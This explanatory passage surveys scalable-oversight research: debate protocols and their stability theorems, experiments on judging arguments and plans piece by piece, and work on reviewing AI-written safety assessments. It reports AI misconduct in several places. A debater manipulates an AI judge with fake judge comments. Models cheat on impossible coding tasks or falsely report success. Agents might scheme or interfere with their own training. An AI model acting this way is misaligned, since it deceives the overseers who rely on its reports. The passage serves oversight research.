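*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which one debater, Alice, writes out every step of her reasoning, so any flaw must appear in the transcript. The other debater, Bob, searches the transcript for a faulty step, and the judge looks at the step he disputes. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation and the judge needs even less. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument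 is, so a person might read a few sentences of a legal contract of any length. Each step draws on particular earlier entries, so the transcript also records which steps depend on which.

The factoring trick fails here because Alice can't write out a check of 10<sup>308</sup> numbers. But honest debaters also have to write out their full arguments. To defend a change to a large program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. An AI system that reached a correct conclusion through experience with many similar cases may have no such argument to write down.

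### Prover-estimator debate, round by round

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) again lets Alice, the prover, split claims without writing everything out, but it gives Bob, the estimator, an easier job. Bob only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the flaw, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

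Both debaters know in advance the rule that turns answers to *q* subclaims into an answer to the claim above them. They also know the number of times *d* that Alice will split a claim, and a number ρ (rho) that sets how sensitive an argument may be. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the original question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> if it matches Alice's answer.
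2. Alice states whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, about right or too high, and splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Another random draw picks one of these combinations, and the agreed rule converts it into true or false for the claim above. Alice is paid according to how far this result differs from Bob's earlier probability, in the direction that Alice named.
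5. Alice chooses one subclaim to pursue, and Bob's probability for it becomes the one in dispute. Steps 2 to 5 repeat, with stakes ρ times as high each time.
6. After the last split, a human judgement settles the chosen subclaim, and Alice gains or loses the difference between that judgement and Bob's probability.

In symbols, the payment at level *k*, which counts down from *d* to 0, is

*r*<sub>*k*</sub> = ρ<sup>−*k*</sup> · *a* · (result − *p*)

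Here *p* is Bob's probability for the claim in dispute, and the result is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The value of *a* is 1 if Alice called Bob's probability too low, 0 if about right and −1 if too high. Alice gains on average only by spotting that Bob's new probabilities contradict the old ones, or that Bob's last probability was wrong, and by correctly calling the disputed probability too low or too high.

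On the factoring problem, Bob gives Alice's claim a probability of 0%, so Alice earns nothing in the first step. When Alice offers ten intervals, Bob says that exactly one contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each claim of "no factor here" then has a 90% chance of being true, while the chance that all ten are true is still 0%, which is consistent with Bob's first estimate. When Alice splits one of these intervals, Bob gives 99% to each of the smaller ones, and 99.9% after the third split. If a judge could settle the matter at this point and Alice bet that 99.9% was too low, Alice would win 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and lose 0.999 in the remaining one. Alice would therefore gain nothing on average from the obfuscated argument, even though Bob hasn't found the factor.

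For the general case, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable Bob exists. Their construction starts with even probabilities, corrects them whenever Alice could exploit an error, and needs only a limited number of corrections. Developers couldn't run this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows only that Bob's strategy is simple enough that training might find it.

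### Stability

The honest side can also lose under these rules, depending on stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of subclaims change the conclusion's probability only a little.

Let *z* be the list of correct answers to the *q* subclaims and *M* the rule that combines them. Now imagine any random list of answers *z*′ in which each answer, taken singly, has at most a chance ε of being wrong. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0 and every such *z*′,

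P[*M*(*z*′) ≠ *M*(*z*)] ≤ ρε

The smallest ρ for which this holds can serve as the split's value, and a low value means the argument is robust. The definition allows the errors to be related in any way. An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which caused a mistake in the main theorem. The July 2026 version uses the plain probability that each answer is wrong, and credits three of its six authors with finding and fixing the error.

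The paper's example is a claim that most published studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do, say 400 of 600. About 100 of the 400 favourable studies must be wrong to overturn the majority. If someone reverses 100 of them at random, each has a one in four chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is certain to be wrong. Here ε is 1/4 and the chance of a wrong conclusion is 1, so ρ must be at least 4. It needn't be higher, because if each study has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the average number of errors among the 400 is at most 400ε. The chance of 100 or more errors is therefore at most 4ε.

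A claim that needs all *q* of its subclaims to be true has ρ = *q*. To see that ρ must be at least *q*, suppose all the subclaims are true and someone picks one at random and reverses its answer. Each answer then has only a 1/*q* chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is always wrong. ρ needn't be larger than *q*, because if each answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most *q*ε. For the ten-part plan whose parts each had a 95% chance of working, this means the chance of failure could be as high as ten times 5%, or 50%.

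The same reasoning applies to any claim that needs a certain number of its subclaims to be true. If *m* subclaims are true and at least *s* errors among them are needed to overturn the conclusion, the value is *m*/*s*.

| What the claim needs | Subclaims that are true | Errors needed to overturn it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Any 8 of 10 | 10 | 3 | 3.3 |
| A majority of 99 | 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
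| A majority of 99 | 50 | 1 | 50 |

Alice can lower the value by adding redundant evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that in code review, this would mean supplying enough overlapping tests that the case for the code still holds if any one of them is in doubt.

Critics who know what is wrong with a plan can also make a more stable argument than those defending a safe one. Suppose a plan needs ten conditions and exactly one of them fails. A reviewer would wrongly approve the plan only by misjudging that one condition, so showing that the plan is unsafe by naming the flaw has a value of 1. Showing that a plan is safe by confirming all ten conditions has a value of 10.

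### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has two halves. Completeness means that an honest Alice can win. Suppose that, on all but a fraction γ of questions, Alice can answer the question and every subclaim that might come up, and that on all but a fraction γ the splits are ρ-stable. Then Alice has a strategy that works on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions, against any Bob, however powerful. If *V* is Alice's total payment, the strategy earns an average over the random draws of

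E[*V*] ≥ 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>

Soundness limits what a dishonest Alice can earn. For any strategy that Alice adopts, some Bob with comparable computing power can hold Alice's average payment across questions to

E[*V*] ≤ P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + η

Developers can make the allowance η as small as they like, so an Alice who answers 70% of questions correctly can earn little more than 70% of what a fully honest Alice is sure to earn when completeness holds. But a smaller η requires more computation from Bob. His work also grows with 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split claims into only a few subclaims at a time.

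Soundness holds without stability, even if Alice's splits are extremely delicate and nobody can answer the subclaims. However, a correct argument can fail if it is delicate, because a dishonest Bob can respond to it just as the honest Bob responded to the factoring argument.

Suppose a true claim depends on ten subclaims, each of which depends on ten more, and that after three such splits all 1,000 claims at the bottom are true. The developers have set ρ to 4. If Bob were honest, he would give the top claim a probability of 100%, and Alice would score 1/4<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.0039. A dishonest Bob instead gives it 0% and says that one of the ten subclaims must be false, but that nobody can tell which. He then gives probabilities of 90%, 99% and 99.9% to the claims at the next three levels, and these are consistent from round to round. The judge finds the last claim true, and Alice scores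 0.001. Bob therefore loses about a quarter as much by lying as he would have by being honest.

If the developers raise ρ to 10, Bob's penalty for honesty falls to 0.0001 while his penalty for lying stays at 0.001, so honesty is again his better strategy. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρ<sup>*d*</sup> debates to produce a useful signal, which here is 10<sup>3</sup>, the number of claims at the bottom of the tree. Smaller splits don't help either. A true claim that needs both of two subclaims has value 2, but reaching 1,024 claims at the bottom then takes ten rounds of splitting, so training still needs on the order of 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, debates.

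The protocol therefore tends to reject a delicately coupled argument, even a correct one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when the splits are unstable. But Alice needs only one stable way to make the case, and training should push Alice towards it. For mathematical proofs, which usually depend on every step, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply a version that a computer can check.

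*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns this tendency into an explicit rule. In its protocol, Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob wins at once if he shows that the split's value is above the permitted ρ. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with a higher chance of picking those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues there until a human judges the last subclaim. If Alice's original answer was wrong, each debate has a chance of at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup> of exposing it. This guarantee holds for every question, whereas soundness in prover-estimator debate holds only on average.

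They also prove that no other set of rules can do much better if it can learn what people think only by asking them. If every split has a value of at least ρ and each claim at the bottom requires a different question for the judge, a reliable checker needs on the order of ρ<sup>*d*</sup> human judgements. For the claim that rests on 1,000 others, a checker needs at least 900 judgements to be right at least 95% of the time. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a method in which a single AI system proves its answer without an opponent, but a similar limit appears. As Li and colleagues describe it, the method works if the result would survive corruption of a small fraction of the human answers, or if those answers follow a simple algebraic pattern.

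### From arguments to plans

These theorems concern yes-or-no questions and assume a reliable human judgement at the end of each line of debate. Applying them to plans is an inference. "Is this plan safe?" is a yes-or-no question, but two of the assumptions are harder to satisfy for a plan than for the examples in the papers.

The rule for combining answers has to be right. Suppose Alice defends proposals A, B and C with the rule that a plan is safe when no part causes a shortage alone. An honest Bob has to accept all three subclaims, so the debate approves the plan even though the proposals together cause a shortage. The theorems exclude this case by assuming that correct answers to the subclaims always give the correct answer to the claim they were split from. Li and colleagues also require that a person can easily verify this for each split. With a tightly coupled plan, that check may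 take most of the reviewer's effort, because it requires knowing how the parts interact.

Once the rule is right, stability depends on how much slack the plan has. The case for the full grid plan, including the battery, rests on five figures: the 150 MW margin and the four changes to it. Suppose a mistake in any of them would reduce the spare capacity by 100 MW. With 10 MW to spare, one mistake overturns the conclusion, so the value is 5. On the grid with 1,500 MW of firm capacity, the same plan leaves 360 MW to spare. It would take four mistakes to cause a shortage, so the value falls to 1.25.

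Separable parts therefore don't guarantee a low value. If a plan has 20 parts that don't affect each other, but a single unsafe part would be a disaster, the claim that the plan is safe still depends on all 20 parts passing, so its value is 20. Coupling makes this worse by adding conditions on how the parts fit together, each of which may be essential.

The other assumption is that the judge is reliable. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows that when debate is used to teach a model, a few mistaken judgements can cause a large error in what the model learns. It also identifies cases in which an adversarial debate isn't the best way to learn from a judge. Some critics doubt that any protocol can recombine judgements whose errors are correlated.

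### Recent experiments

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI system proposed answers to coding and logic problems and another criticised them. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in these experiments only when the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was alone. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals made no difference. If this carries over to coupled plans, a critic that can't recognise that the parts conflict won't discover it by arguing for longer.

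*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) covers training in which an AI judge supplies the rewards. Without an opponent, Alice learned to manipulate the judge, for example by inserting fake comments from the judge or by declaring the problem flawed. With debate, accuracy on problems held back from training took longer to reach its peak but then stayed there instead of declining as training continued.

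The choice of judge seems to matter too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debaters had to defend an assigned side for three rounds without conceding. Human judges corrected their mistakes, but weaker AI judges didn't. Most debate experiments have used language models as judges, so their results may not carry over to people.

These experiments mainly concern verdicts on whole answers. The 2020 physics debates are more direct evidence about arguments whose steps depend on each other, and in them the honest side often couldn't find the flaw.

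## How well do people judge a whole from its pieces?

Amplification depends on people being able to reach a sound verdict on a whole problem together when each of them sees only a small piece. Ought tested this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) by asking people to judge arguments about film reviews and showing each judge only one step.

### One step of an argument at a time

An expert read a whole review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then built a tree-shaped argument for the claim, in which subclaims supported the main claim and short quotes from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotes meant to undermine each step.

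Some judges saw one subclaim with its quotes and rated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and rated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. Ought's method therefore checked how the parts fit together, which component review does not do. A tree passed only if every step passed, including this check.

The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and 2,722 judgements. At least four people judged each step. To turn the ratings into a verdict, the researchers chose which rating to use, such as the median or one near the lowest, and how high it had to be. They chose both after seeing the data, and the results depended heavily on these choices. The table gives results for trees with both layers, which Ought calls depth 2. Precision is the share of passed claims that were true, and recall is the share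 of true claims that passed.

| Rating used for each step | Pass mark | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (close to the lowest) | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st percentile | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Median | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With the best settings, 11 trees passed, 10 of them for true claims, but 14 true claims failed. The verdicts were correct for 34 of the 49 trees, an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every tree. With so few trees, luck alone could move the 0.69 by about 12 points either way. The arguments helped, since people who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. But simpler trees, with quotes attached directly to the main claim, reached 0.65 with their own best settings, so the experiment doesn't show that the second layer added anything.

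Low recall is expected when a single doubtful step is enough to reject the whole tree. Trees had 4.2 steps on average. If every step of a true tree had the same, independent chance of passing, a recall of 0.42 would mean that each step passed about 81% of the time. At that rate, a sound argument with 20 steps would pass less than 2% of the time.

### Context that doesn't fit in a quote

Ought also examined nine false claims that passed and 12 true claims that failed. Several of the false claims passed because a quote read differently on its own than in the full review. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "kids" and "brats", which could describe teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. Details elsewhere in the review made this clear, such as one character being a college graduate.

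In Ought's notation, *S* is the claim, *q* the quote and *t* the full text. In such cases

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

The second expert could answer only with quotes totaling about 200 characters, while the relevant context might be scattered across a 5,000-character review. The expert had read the whole review and could see why the claim was wrong, but could not show this to a judge who saw only one step. This differs from an obfuscated argument, in which nobody can find the flaw.

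Some true claims failed because of the same dependence on context. One review described a film's heroine meeting a racist patient, a driver whose truck belches smoke and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. No single sentence reveals much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable. A few short quotes couldn't convey that, just as the battery in the grid example looks useless until a reviewer sees the other three proposals.

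The check on how the parts fit together didn't always help. In one tree, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. In fact, the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The judges didn't notice that the subclaims failed to establish the main claim. For eight of the nine false claims that passed, judges had overlooked missing evidence of some kind.

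Ought warned against reading too much into the results. Its employees wrote the claims and the trees, following instructions to choose claims that suited two layers of argument. Some judges saw more than one step of the same tree, although the researchers excluded judgements when people reported this. Ought expected larger trees, better instructions and rebuttals in the experts' own words to improve the results, but it hadn't tested these changes.

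### Programming in relay

An earlier experiment, run from September to November 2018 with help from Ought, asked people to produce work in pieces. Its 103 volunteers, all programmers, worked on mathematical puzzles in ten-minute turns. Each player read the notes and code left by earlier players, added to them and passed them on. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

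The volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. On one puzzle, a chain of 41 people made substantial progress, but a one-line bug that mishandled the first digit of a number remained at the end. The puzzle was so complicated that players struggled to find the bug in ten minutes. On another puzzle, the final answer was wrong by only a hundred-millionth.

The organisers concluded only that relay work by inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone. They made no rigorous comparison, and many chains were short, with 15 of the 40 puzzles attracting no more than five players. Players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. Some of the failures may be weak evidence about working in pieces, because the players might have needed more time even working alone.

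One player's recollections are more informative about dependence. This player recalled making the most progress when the notes included a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In other turns, just reading the puzzle and ten pages of notes took the full ten minutes. The prime test is a separable part because a programmer can write and check it without knowing how the rest of the program uses the result.

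### Splitting text into claims

Studies of automated fact-checking have much larger samples, although the judges are usually AI models. Many systems split a passage into short claims, look up evidence for each, and combine the verdicts. Studies disagree about whether splitting helps. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that splitting claims about numbers raised a combined measure of precision and recall by 31.6%. *MiniCheck* (2024) found no consistent benefit, at two to four times the cost. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made verdicts worse, mainly because some questions led the model to side issues.

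Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tried to explain such disagreements in *Decomposition Dilemmas* by comparing three ways of splitting text and several checking models. They mainly measured balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported ones. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| Text | Checker | Not split | Split in three ways |
|---|---|---|---|
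| Wikipedia claims | weak | 54.8% | 52.2–56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims | stronger | 80.0% | 71.1–76.8% |
| The same claims with the preceding sentences | stronger | 55.5% | 55.6–56.5% |
| ChatGPT answers | stronger | 56.8% | 56.3–59.0% |
| ChatGPT answers | strongest | 65.3% | 57.9–67.3% |

Splitting tended to help when the checker was weak or the text was long. The gains were at most about two percentage points, though, while the losses reached nine. Hu and colleagues describe the trade-off with a formula. Let *A*(*k*) be the checker's accuracy on text of complexity *k*. Splitting reduces the complexity from *k*<sub>o</sub> to *k*<sub>d</sub>, but it also raises the chance of an error in splitting the text or finding evidence, from *e* to *E*. The gain is

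*A*(*k*<sub>d</sub>)(1 − *E*) − *A*(*k*<sub>o</sub>)(1 − *e*)

If the error rates *e* and *E* are 5% and 15%, a weak checker whose accuracy rises from 60% on the whole text to 80% on the pieces gains 11 points overall, while a strong checker that goes from 85% to 90% loses about four. These numbers are illustrative, because Hu and colleagues didn't measure the two error rates.

They also classified the mistakes that splitting introduces. Pieces can be vague, redundant or different in meaning from the original, and they can lose a logical relationship such as cause or contrast. For example, a sentence might say that an operator closed a power plant because a new battery had come into service. Splitting it gives two claims, that the plant closed and that the battery came into service, and both could be true even if the plant closed a year before the battery was ready. In one case, asking a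 model to look for such mistakes and revise the split raised balanced accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0%, but checking the same text whole had already given 65.3%.

In another test, Hu and colleagues joined one to nine statements from a chatbot's answers into a text and had a model split each text into a set number of pieces. For texts of nine statements, a score that combines precision and recall rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. For single statements, more pieces only lowered the score, from 0.94 to 0.85.

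Hu and colleagues counted a joined text as unsupported if any statement in it was false and as supported otherwise, so these texts resemble a separable plan. The test couldn't reveal the failure that matters most for a tightly coupled plan, because no text could consist of true statements that were misleading together. It measured how well a checker finds one bad part among several good ones, which is what component review does best.

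*CREDENCE* (2026) describes how a model that judges a claim in one pass can overlook evidence against one of its three assertions when the evidence strongly supports the other two. Judging each assertion separately exposes the false one. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) has a category for the opposite problem, where evidence supports a claim locally but context, missing conditions or omitted facts defeat that support. Its method splits a claim to find evidence, then scores that evidence against the full claim, which restores some of the lost context. It doesn't solve half-truths, where the missing context is hidden.

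*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) varied the evidence that accompanied each piece of a claim. Annotators judged 1,169 subclaims taken from 399 rumours posted on Twitter during five news events, and marked the sentences that supported each verdict. An AI model then judged the full rumours. It scored 0.56 out of 1 when the rumours were not split. The score rose to 0.63 when the model was given the subclaims, the annotators' verdicts and the matching evidence. When each subclaim came with all the evidence for the whole rumour, the score was 0.59, which might be no real improvement over 0.56.

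Mistaken verdicts on the pieces did more damage when all the evidence was repeated than when the evidence was matched. When Akhter and colleagues replaced the annotators' verdicts with a model's, the score was 0.43 with all the evidence repeated and 0.60 with matching evidence. Their results give only modest support to their recommendation that a checker leave a subclaim undecided when it is unsure. The most cautious model they tried caught only 4% of the false subclaims and led to a final score of 0.58 with matching evidence, slightly below the less cautious model's score.

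The score of 0.63 is more worrying for component review than any of the failures, because the model had the annotators' verdict on every piece, with evidence for each, and still often misjudged the whole. Some of these errors may be due to the model, which was fairly small, or to disagreement between the people who labelled the rumours and those who labelled the subclaims. But the score suggests that combining verdicts can be difficult even when the verdicts are good.

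Akhter and colleagues say it is still an open question whether subclaims help human fact-checkers. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) report that when an AI system had split up tasks and partly filled them in, people's overall accuracy was slightly higher, but they corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes.

### Estimating a number from its parts

The best evidence for decomposition comes from numerical estimates. Most people have no idea how many copies a new magazine about exotic animals would sell, but they can do better by estimating the number of households, the share that keep exotic animals and the share of those that would subscribe, and multiplying the three. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, found that accuracy may improve when people estimate the parts and a computer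 combines them.

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) asked when estimating a quantity from its parts works. They gave ten problems to 280 people, who estimated each quantity either directly or from its parts. The table shows the typical factor by which estimates were wrong for six of the problems. A factor of 2 means the estimate was twice or half the correct value.

| Quantity | Correct answer | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
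|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting the problem helped with five of the six very large numbers and hurt with three of the four smaller ones. People have little feel for numbers in the millions, and splitting can let them work with more familiar quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong mention that the 1975 paper reported 66.5 billion cards sent to a Philadelphia radio station, when the true figure was 66.5 million. Later papers repeated the error.

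They also set out two conditions for the parts. People should be able to estimate each part more accurately than the whole, in relative terms, and the errors in the parts shouldn't be strongly and positively correlated. If two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If one is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the product is only 4% too low. The immigration problem met neither condition, because people disagreed about each part as much as about the total and their errors weren't independent.

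In these problems, the researchers had already worked out the formula for combining the parts. Because the formula multiplies them, the effect of an error in one part depends on the others, but each part still has its own correct answer. For example, people can estimate what share of households keep exotic animals without knowing how many households there are. A reviewer of a tightly coupled plan often lacks such a formula. For the example grid, the experiments support asking specialists how much each proposal changes the winter margin, but they don't show that the same specialists could have discovered that the margin was the quantity to add up.

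### Can people split up most problems?

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has argued against relying on problem factorisation, or decomposition, to make AI safe. He accepts that some work divides well, as on an assembly line. But he objects that an oversight scheme based on decomposition has to divide nearly every problem it is applied to, including all the subproblems, and that one part nobody can split without losing something crucial could ruin the result. He described his argument as a deliberately one-sided account of his intuitions.

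Much of Wentworth's evidence comes from ordinary business. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law, but he expects an owner who is also an expert in contracts to write a much better one than the two working together. He makes a similar comparison between product designers and engineers. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, yet he sees no general solution. He also cites the relay experiment, based on a participant's account that the shared notes were mostly useless and that someone would eventually ignore them and solve the puzzle alone. That account is harsher than the organisers' own, which includes puzzles where players built quickly on each other's work.

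An engineer who shares this scepticism says that, in his experience, ten people can design a more complex device than one person, but only if they keep explaining their work to each other until their knowledge overlaps heavily. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is a different algorithm, or finding out that users didn't need what the team thought they did. A laser specialist who sees only the laser can't find either solution. For plan review, this is the strongest argument on Wentworth's side, because it shows what goes wrong when each person knows only one part.

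Organisations do things no individual could, largely by dividing the work, but their success isn't evidence that people can work well when each sees only a small piece. Employees can talk to each other, read each other's work and spend years learning how the company operates. One critic pointed out that among companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, value rises roughly in line with the number of employees, and that nearly all those sold or listed for more than $100 million had more than 100 staff. Wentworth answered that success leads companies to hire, and that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. Neither point settles how well people would work without the advantages employees have.

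Other critics argued that groups of AI systems would avoid some problems of human organisations. Copies of one system could share a goal, which would remove office politics, and developers could work out a careful procedure once and use it for every copy. Wentworth replied that start-ups of about 20 people who want the same thing still have trouble coordinating. He also expected persuasive mistakes to spread, because each coordinator passes upward whatever seems convincing.

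A group of housemates faced a small version of the information problem. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they spent hours every week negotiating rules about visitors, walks and takeaway food. Then they agreed that anyone could do anything, as long as they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. The housemates trusted each other completely, but they hadn't known how much each activity burdened the others. The charge put that information into a single number, much as the winter margin does for the grid.

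Ought's experiments don't settle the dispute. Its arguments had only a few steps, and its researchers expected deeper trees to handle more. People in the relay had ten minutes each for work that can take longer than that just to understand. Before any relay was run, a researcher who disagreed with Wentworth predicted that the harder puzzles would go badly, and said he would be more optimistic about 30-minute turns. His prediction suggests that the poor results were due to the time limit at least as much as to any general inability to split problems.

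Most of this argument is about producing work, whereas component review starts with a finished plan. A finished plan could be easier to split, since the AI system that wrote it can describe how the parts connect. But Ought's judges also reviewed finished arguments and still missed gaps between the subclaims and the main claim.

### Separating dependence from difficulty

Dependence between the parts was rarely the only possible reason that people or models failed in these studies. Ought's most troublesome quotes relied on context, but many were also ironic or figurative. The relay puzzles required mathematical insight as well as coordination. Hu and colleagues changed the length of the text, and MacGregor and Armstrong compared large quantities with small ones. None of the studies kept the pieces equally difficult while changing how much each piece depended on the others.

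An experiment based on the grid example could do this. The wording of the four proposals would stay the same, but half the reviewers would be told that the grid has 1,150 MW of firm capacity and half that it has 1,500 MW. The arithmetic is equally easy in both cases, but the right verdict on one proposal depends on the other three only on the smaller grid. Within each half, some reviewers would see one proposal and others all four. If seeing only one proposal reduced accuracy much more on the smaller grid, dependence would be the likely cause. A third group could see one proposal with its interface condition, to test how much of the lost accuracy a single written sentence can restore.

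## What makes AI-generated plans harder to review in parts?

People produced most of the arguments, puzzle notes and estimates in the experiments above. Plans written by AI systems are also harder to review because of how developers train the systems and how much work the systems produce. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI-written research could convince careful reviewers that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI system is trying to deceive them.

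Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, consider a programme in which each generation of AI agents writes papers on whether the next is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. People or agents then combine the papers into one estimate of the risk. Reviewing this body of research is similar to reviewing a plan, because one decision rests on many parts that nobody can easily check together.

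### Mistakes that get past reviewers

Developers often reward an AI system for work that people approve of. This removes the mistakes that reviewers notice but leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, of which reviewers would notice 80. If training removes 70 of those 80 and none of the others, the agent makes only 30 mistakes, but reviewers would miss 20 of them. The share they miss rises from a fifth to two-thirds.

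Training an agent on the approval of reviewers who see one part of a plan at a time would teach it to write parts that look good alone, but would not reward it for making them fit together.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. In their example, an agent saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the name reveals to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer could approve the test without thinking about the file name, since the harm comes only from the two together. Agents also write faster than people, so reviewers have more to read and less time for each item. Eventually, people may be unable to follow some of the agents' arguments at all.

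Little of this has been measured. The main figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite come from developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results show that models produce misleading work when they can't do the task, but not that reviewers miss it. Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The claim that training concentrates errors where reviewers don't look is still a prediction, though a plausible one.

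### Ten correct papers and a wrong conclusion

A safety assessment can fail even if every paper behind it is right about its own result and uncertainty, because someone may combine the papers wrongly. This is the research equivalent of an integration failure. Bowkis and colleagues think it is likely because of correlated errors, which tend to occur together because the judgements share a source, method or assumption.

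Ten papers might each give some evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. The risk looks low if the papers are independent, but if all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave and that theory is wrong, they all fail together.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper's favourable result is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming. Ten independent results are then 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times as likely if the agent isn't scheming, which lowers the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would produce ten favourable results just as often as a harmless one. Relative to a harmless agent, the likelihood of these results from a scheming agent is

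0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

and the chance of scheming is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. That is roughly 90 times the first estimate, although no paper has changed. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would barely help.

Shared failures do harm here because the papers work like backups rather than parts that are all needed. A reviewer therefore has to know what role each judgement plays before deciding whether a correlation helps or hurts.

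The correlations can be hard to find. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be related even when no two of them are. For example, when two coins are tossed, the result of each toss and whether the results match are three facts. Any two of them are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. The relations can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

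Human errors can also be correlated, because reviewers share biases and researchers in one field share methods and assumptions. Copies of an AI agent share model weights, training data and training methods as well, so ten papers from ten copies may contain much less independent judgement than ten papers from ten laboratories. Reviewers could base the decision on a few key papers, but then somebody has to trust the agent that picks them.

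Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing schemes for scalable oversight, such as debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling, can't handle such assessments because they have no satisfactory way to recombine correlated, uncertain judgements. Prover-estimator debate is a partial exception, since the estimator's probabilities can represent any correlation among the subclaims. But it can handle only a few subclaims at a time, and it needs an agreed rule for combining them, which nobody has for ten papers about scheming. The objection seems right for the assessments that Bowkis and colleagues have in mind, though it too rests on argument. They propose testing it by asking agents to predict sets of correlated events.

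### How closely people look at an agent's actions

There are better measurements of how people review single actions. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requested actions are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

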